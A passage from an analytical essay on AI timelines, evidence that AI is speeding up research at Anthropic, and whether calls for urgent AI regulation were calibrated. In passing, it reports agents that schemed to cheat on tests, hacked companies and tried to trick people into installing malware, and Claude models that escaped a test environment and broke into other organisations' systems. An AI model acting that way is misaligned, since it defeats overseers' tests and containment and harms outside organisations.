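| Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
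| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, because nearly all the methods rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or both. An error in either would shift several of the dates together. The full model gives a later date when it must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

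The earliest date in the table is the least reliable. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave that 1.7-fold speed-up less than a 4% chance, so discarding the runs without it leaves a small and perhaps unusual set. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

Raising that 4% chance to even odds takes evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's estimate can't be that strong, since METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3. Anyone who took the August model seriously should therefore believe in a speed-up somewhat below 1.7. The group mostly concluded instead that the model had been wrong. That may be the better judgement, because Anthropic's internal figures had been moving toward two since the summer. But it means the November dates depend much more on one assessment of one company than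 on two years of modelling.

### Reasons to think the speed-up is smaller

The blogger who criticized Cotra's biological anchors also questions whether AI agents are now accelerating research. His comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), posted after METR's assessment came out, cites Epoch AI's index, on which the best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time and accounted for nearly all of the acceleration. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. He argues that if AI agents were now adding to the gain from reasoning models, the frontier should have sped up twice and be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

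On this reading, Anthropic got large-scale reasoning training to work a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's acceleration lasted, and it can't have come from AI agents, which were not good enough in 2024. A new training method can evidently double a company's pace of progress for a long time without AI speeding up its research.

METR's findings are consistent with Anthropic having caught up on a method. METR thought factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included is about what one would expect if Anthropic had partly been catching up. However, METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster, and it saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, which readers can't see. Anthropic's scores through 2027 should help show which explanation is right. If AI is responsible and its contribution keeps growing,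 the scores should rise at an increasing rate. If Anthropic caught up on a method, they should keep rising at about the present rate or slow down.

A second doubt is that Claude Mythos Preview scored so far above its predecessors that a single jump could look like faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the data well. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models only, a case can be made for a jump with no change in the rate, but the newer internal models don't fit that version. Growth still accelerates if dprkay's version is right, though by less than 1.9 times.

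The index may overstate recent models' abilities. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos's jump on the index into a task horizon of 87 hours. METR's own measurement was at least 16 hours, with an interval whose upper end was 55 hours. METR's old tasks were unreliable at that length, but the mismatch could also arise if Anthropic had tuned the model to benchmarks, or if the conversion fails at that level. Twice the pace on well-specified benchmark tasks might also mean a much smaller gain on the open-ended work that research depends on.

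Nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any Chinese company. Anthropic may be unusual in how heavily its staff use AI to write code.

### An automated researcher by 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed in 2024 that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. As of December 2026, no company has such an AI. At Anthropic, where the public evidence of a speed-up is best, people still choose the direction of the work, and AI cannot yet handle the most important parts of training on its own.

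The claim is nonetheless better supported than when he made it in 2024, when it depended on a guess that models would overcome their remaining handicaps. There is now outside evidence, though partly hidden, that AI has sped up AI progress at one leading company, probably by a factor of 1.3 to 2. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

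If METR's central estimate is right and the speed-up keeps growing, Aschenbrenner's date has about even odds of being met. If most of the acceleration came from a training method that OpenAI had first, the date will probably slip to 2028 or later. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 requires more than his claim did, because a company would have to prefer AI researchers working alone to the best human ones. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but Anthropic's chief executive has been asking the industry to slow down since September.

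## Whether the urgency behind the governance turn was calibrated

The argument that moved people into AI policy in 2023 runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI may arrive within *N* years.
2. Alignment research will not be ready by then.
3. Laws, and the institutions that enforce them, take years to build.
4. So policy work should start now.

The forecasting record tests only the claim about when AGI will arrive. A forecaster could be right about that and still be wrong about alignment, and nobody keeps a comparable record of how close researchers are to solving it. The evidence from 2026 is worrying but indirect. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) cites agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. These incidents show that current methods sometimes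 fail, but they don't show how long it will take to develop better ones.

The conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that an early start leads to better rules sooner. An early start could instead lead to a bad law, or wear out the public's patience before the danger arrives.

### Why the early years matter more than the median

Anyone who wants a rule in place before AI arrives needs to know the chance that AI will arrive first. A median is a poor guide to that chance, as some forecasts from 2022 and 2023 show.

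| Forecaster | Middle of the forecast | Chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2023 | 2036 | 20% by 2027 |
| Bengio, 2023 | About 2035 | 5% before August 2028 |
| Erdil, 2023 | 2063 | 6% by 2027 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2060 | 5% before 2035 |

Bengio's figures assume his range was symmetrical, and the forecasts use different definitions. Even so, Cotra and Bengio had almost the same middle date, but Cotra gave early arrival four times the probability. Bengio signed the pause letter and Erdil is known for long timelines, yet they gave about the same probability of arrival within the next four or five years, so on this argument they had equal reason to hurry.

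Suppose a binding rule takes four years from the first advocacy to the day it applies. If the chance of powerful AI within those four years is 10%, a campaign that starts today has a 10% chance of being late. A campaign that starts later has a higher one. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, then

Chance of being late = 1 − (1 − *p*)^((*L* + *d*)/4)

where *p* is the chance of arrival within four years, *L* is the number of years the rule takes and *d* is the number of years that advocates wait before starting.

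| Chance of arrival within four years | Late if work starts now | Late if work starts in two years | Late if work starts now and the rule takes only two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| 25% | 25% | 35% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 29% |

Waiting two years adds about 5, 10 or 15 percentage points to the risk that the rule comes too late. Starting at once is worthwhile if having the rule in time is worth at least 22, 10 or 7 times the cost of starting early, respectively. The salaries of a few hundred policy staff are tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe, so a 10% chance was enough to justify starting the work. The harm from a bad law is larger than the cost of those salaries and much harder to estimate.

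Someone who believed the 50% row should have doubted that ordinary legislation would help, since even a law begun immediately would come too late half the time. Very short timelines favor measures that take months, such as company commitments and executive orders, or preparing a law so thoroughly that it can pass quickly.

### How long real rules have taken

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before most of the 2023 appeals. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the law entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with the last main ones due in August 2028.

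| Rule | Counted from | Applies from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses of AI | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3¾ years |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4¼ years |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5¼ years |
| EU rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027 | Over 6½ years |
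| EU rules for AI in products such as medical devices | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7¼ years |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | Just under 2 years |

Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for advanced AI, to a bill that was already moving, so a law starting from nothing might have taken longer. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them by 12 to 16 months because, according to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The EU passed the postponement in only eight months, and it took effect six days before the deadline.

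American states have been quicker. The table measures California's time from SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 passed the following year, as did New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in early 2026 with SB 315. These three are mainly transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Such requirements are much easier to agree on than the power to block a model.

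Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July and would set national standards for audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

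None of the three serious bills proposed by 4 December is law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, those measures would start at about the end of 2028, five and three-quarter years after the pause letter. Supporters would also have to get the bill past a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Four years therefore looks optimistic for Congress, though it is about right for Europe.

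The White House can act on AI within weeks. A June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A president can drop such measures as quickly as he adopts them, so they are a poor substitute for a law, but they weaken the claim that all policy takes years.

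In one case the rules have already come too late. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, three years after the pause letter, no US federal law required anyone to test such a model. The EU's AI Act obligations did apply, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that the Commission could not enforce them until that August. Dangerous abilities can arrive well before AGI, so a lead-time calculation based on AGI dates overestimates the time available to make rules.

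### The case that the urgency was overdone

Musk's 2025 deadline for AI smarter than any single human has passed, and so has the Metaculus crowd's January 2026 median for weakly general AI. People who went into policy because they expected such AI by then were wrong about the timing. But the pause letter and the extinction statement gave no arrival date, and a four-year window that began in 2023 runs until 2027.

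A better objection is that rules written early may fit the technology badly. The EU imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. At the rates Epoch AI measured, algorithms have become about 13 times more efficient since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Matching the capability of a model that was exactly at the threshold then would now take about 8 × 10²³ operations, so the new model would not trigger the extra duties. The largest training runs have meanwhile grown about twentyfold, so the threshold also covers a growing number of models far behind the frontier. It also ignores the computing power a model uses while reasoning about an answer, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model one month after the law entered into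 force.

The threshold fits poorly, but this isn't disastrous. The leading models are all far above it, so the law still covers the models that matter most, and the Commission can change the number without a new law. The high-risk rules were a worse failure, because their deadline came before anyone had finished the standards.

Amodei gives the most careful version of the objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of creating pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, and he writes that when a list of requirements is fixed, the ones that hardly matter can take 95% of the compliance effort. He therefore favoured transparency laws at first and binding tests only once the risks were clear, which he thinks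 they now are. He also had an interest in light rules, because he runs a company that stricter laws would have regulated.

His argument is about what kind of rule to write, and it doesn't justify waiting. By June 2026 Amodei himself worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind AI's progress. Legislators can set up a regulator and require companies to report incidents before they know which tests a model should have to pass. Even that takes time, because countries and states disagree about definitions and scope. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that such details have often held up legislation.

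False alarms may also have damaged the safety movement's credibility. Even when a warning of a 10% risk is well calibrated, the event usually doesn't happen, and listeners may remember only that. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Attention then shifted to AI's opportunities. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

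It is hard to tell how much of that swing the alarm caused, since a change of administration and the money at stake in AI would explain much of it. The loss of credibility also seems to have been temporary, since a poll that Transformer published in December 2026 found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. But a temporary loss could still matter a great deal if 2025 was when Congress needed to act. Advocates could have reduced the risk to their credibility by stating a probability, which the pause letter didn't do. If they had warned of a 10% chance, they could have cited that figure when nothing happened.

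The broadest objection comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is about to escape the usual limits on how technologies spread. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their argument that a long chain of causes links a more capable model to its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Companies, institutions and governments can therefore intervene at many points. On this view, the speed of capability growth is less worrying, even if AI starts to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

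They have some good evidence. Large effects on output and employment have not appeared, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. The AI manipulation of elections that many people feared did not happen either, while "AI psychosis" and other harms from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They also note that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. They conclude that governments should rely less on prediction and build resilience, the capacity to respond quickly to harms nobody foresaw.

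Two developments in 2026 challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's case. First, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems, so development can do harm by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that connecting an agent to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that better containment is the sort of outside limit they have in mind. The second development, which is harder to answer, is that AI companies use their own models for research as soon as the models work. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is already speeding up progress, and slow adoption by hospitals or law firms does not delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case holds up well for jobs and economic growth but much less well for automated AI research, the route to danger that most worries people with short timelines.

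Slow adoption isn't a reason to delay policy work, because institutions that can react quickly to surprises also take years to build.

### The case that it was right, or too weak

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. In October 2026 he decided that he had underestimated the pace. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, a rule begun in spring 2023 that took four years to come into force would do so at about the same time. The main parts of the SAFE AI Act would be at least a year late.

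People inside the AI companies have become much more worried. Anthropic said in June that AI might soon start improving itself explosively, and that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, according to Semafor. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

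The statement is milder than the views of some of its signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down. In the text reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down. This is the best evidence that the effort after 2023 was too weak. The pause letter had asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused to stop, and three years later nobody has the tools to check that every developer is complying with one.

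On 3 September, Bores and colleagues, who sponsored the New York, Illinois and California laws, asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Nine days later, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could catch up. Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reprints the essay.

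David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He has a point, because established companies can afford audits that smaller rivals can't. But there are signs that the companies' worry is sincere. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its safeguards, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do to go public this year. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has a 14-day version of the "speed limit" on AI improving itself that Amodei now wants written into law. Two weeks is a small sacrifice, though, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

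Opponents also argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei largely accepts this. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, unless China agrees to slow down too. This limits what a national law could achieve and makes the lead-time problem worse, since an international agreement would probably take longer than any of the laws in the table.

The calls made in 2026 can't show that people were calibrated in 2023, because they rest on three more years of evidence. They also carry the same risk of being false alarms. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet as soon as six months from September. That is an earliest date, so if no takeover has happened by March 2027, it would be little evidence against his warning, but many people will probably remember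 it as a failed prediction.

### What someone could reasonably have concluded in 2023

A calibrated belief, a good decision and a lucky decision are different things. A decision is good if it was the best choice given what the person knew and what was at stake. Someone who campaigned for a state transparency law because they were sure in 2023 that AGI would arrive by 2025 had a badly calibrated belief, though the law may still prove valuable, partly by luck. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 10% and campaigned for the same law made a good decision, even if AGI takes until 2050.

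A bad decision can also turn out well by luck. Even if 2027 passes without AGI or a catastrophe, people who ignored the subject were right to do so only if they had good reason in 2023 to put the chance of either near zero.

Surveyed AI researchers' average forecast was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, and Samotsvety had forecast a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and 31% by 2030. The main expert forecast of a much lower probability was the superforecasters' 1% by 2030, but they had not accounted for Minerva in their first forecasts for the MATH benchmark, which was a reason to give their AGI dates less weight. A careful reader could have defended a probability of about 5% to 25% by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's 50% was an outlier at the time, though it looks less extreme now.

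Such a reader would also have found wide support for modest measures that don't depend on when AGI will arrive. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how AI companies could stop work when tests reveal a danger, cites a survey of 51 experts. 98% agreed that AGI companies should test their models for dangerous abilities, and 93% thought the companies should pause development if the tests found sufficiently dangerous ones.

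With odds of 5% to 25%, and the AI Act already two years in the making, it was reasonable to start immediately on the work that would take longest, such as setting up a regulator with technical staff, incident reporting and ways to verify an international agreement. The exact thresholds and tests could reasonably wait until more was known. The evidence of 2023 did not justify telling the public that AGI would probably arrive by 2026. Nor did it justify dropping alignment research in favour of policy, since the difficulty of alignment was still unknown.
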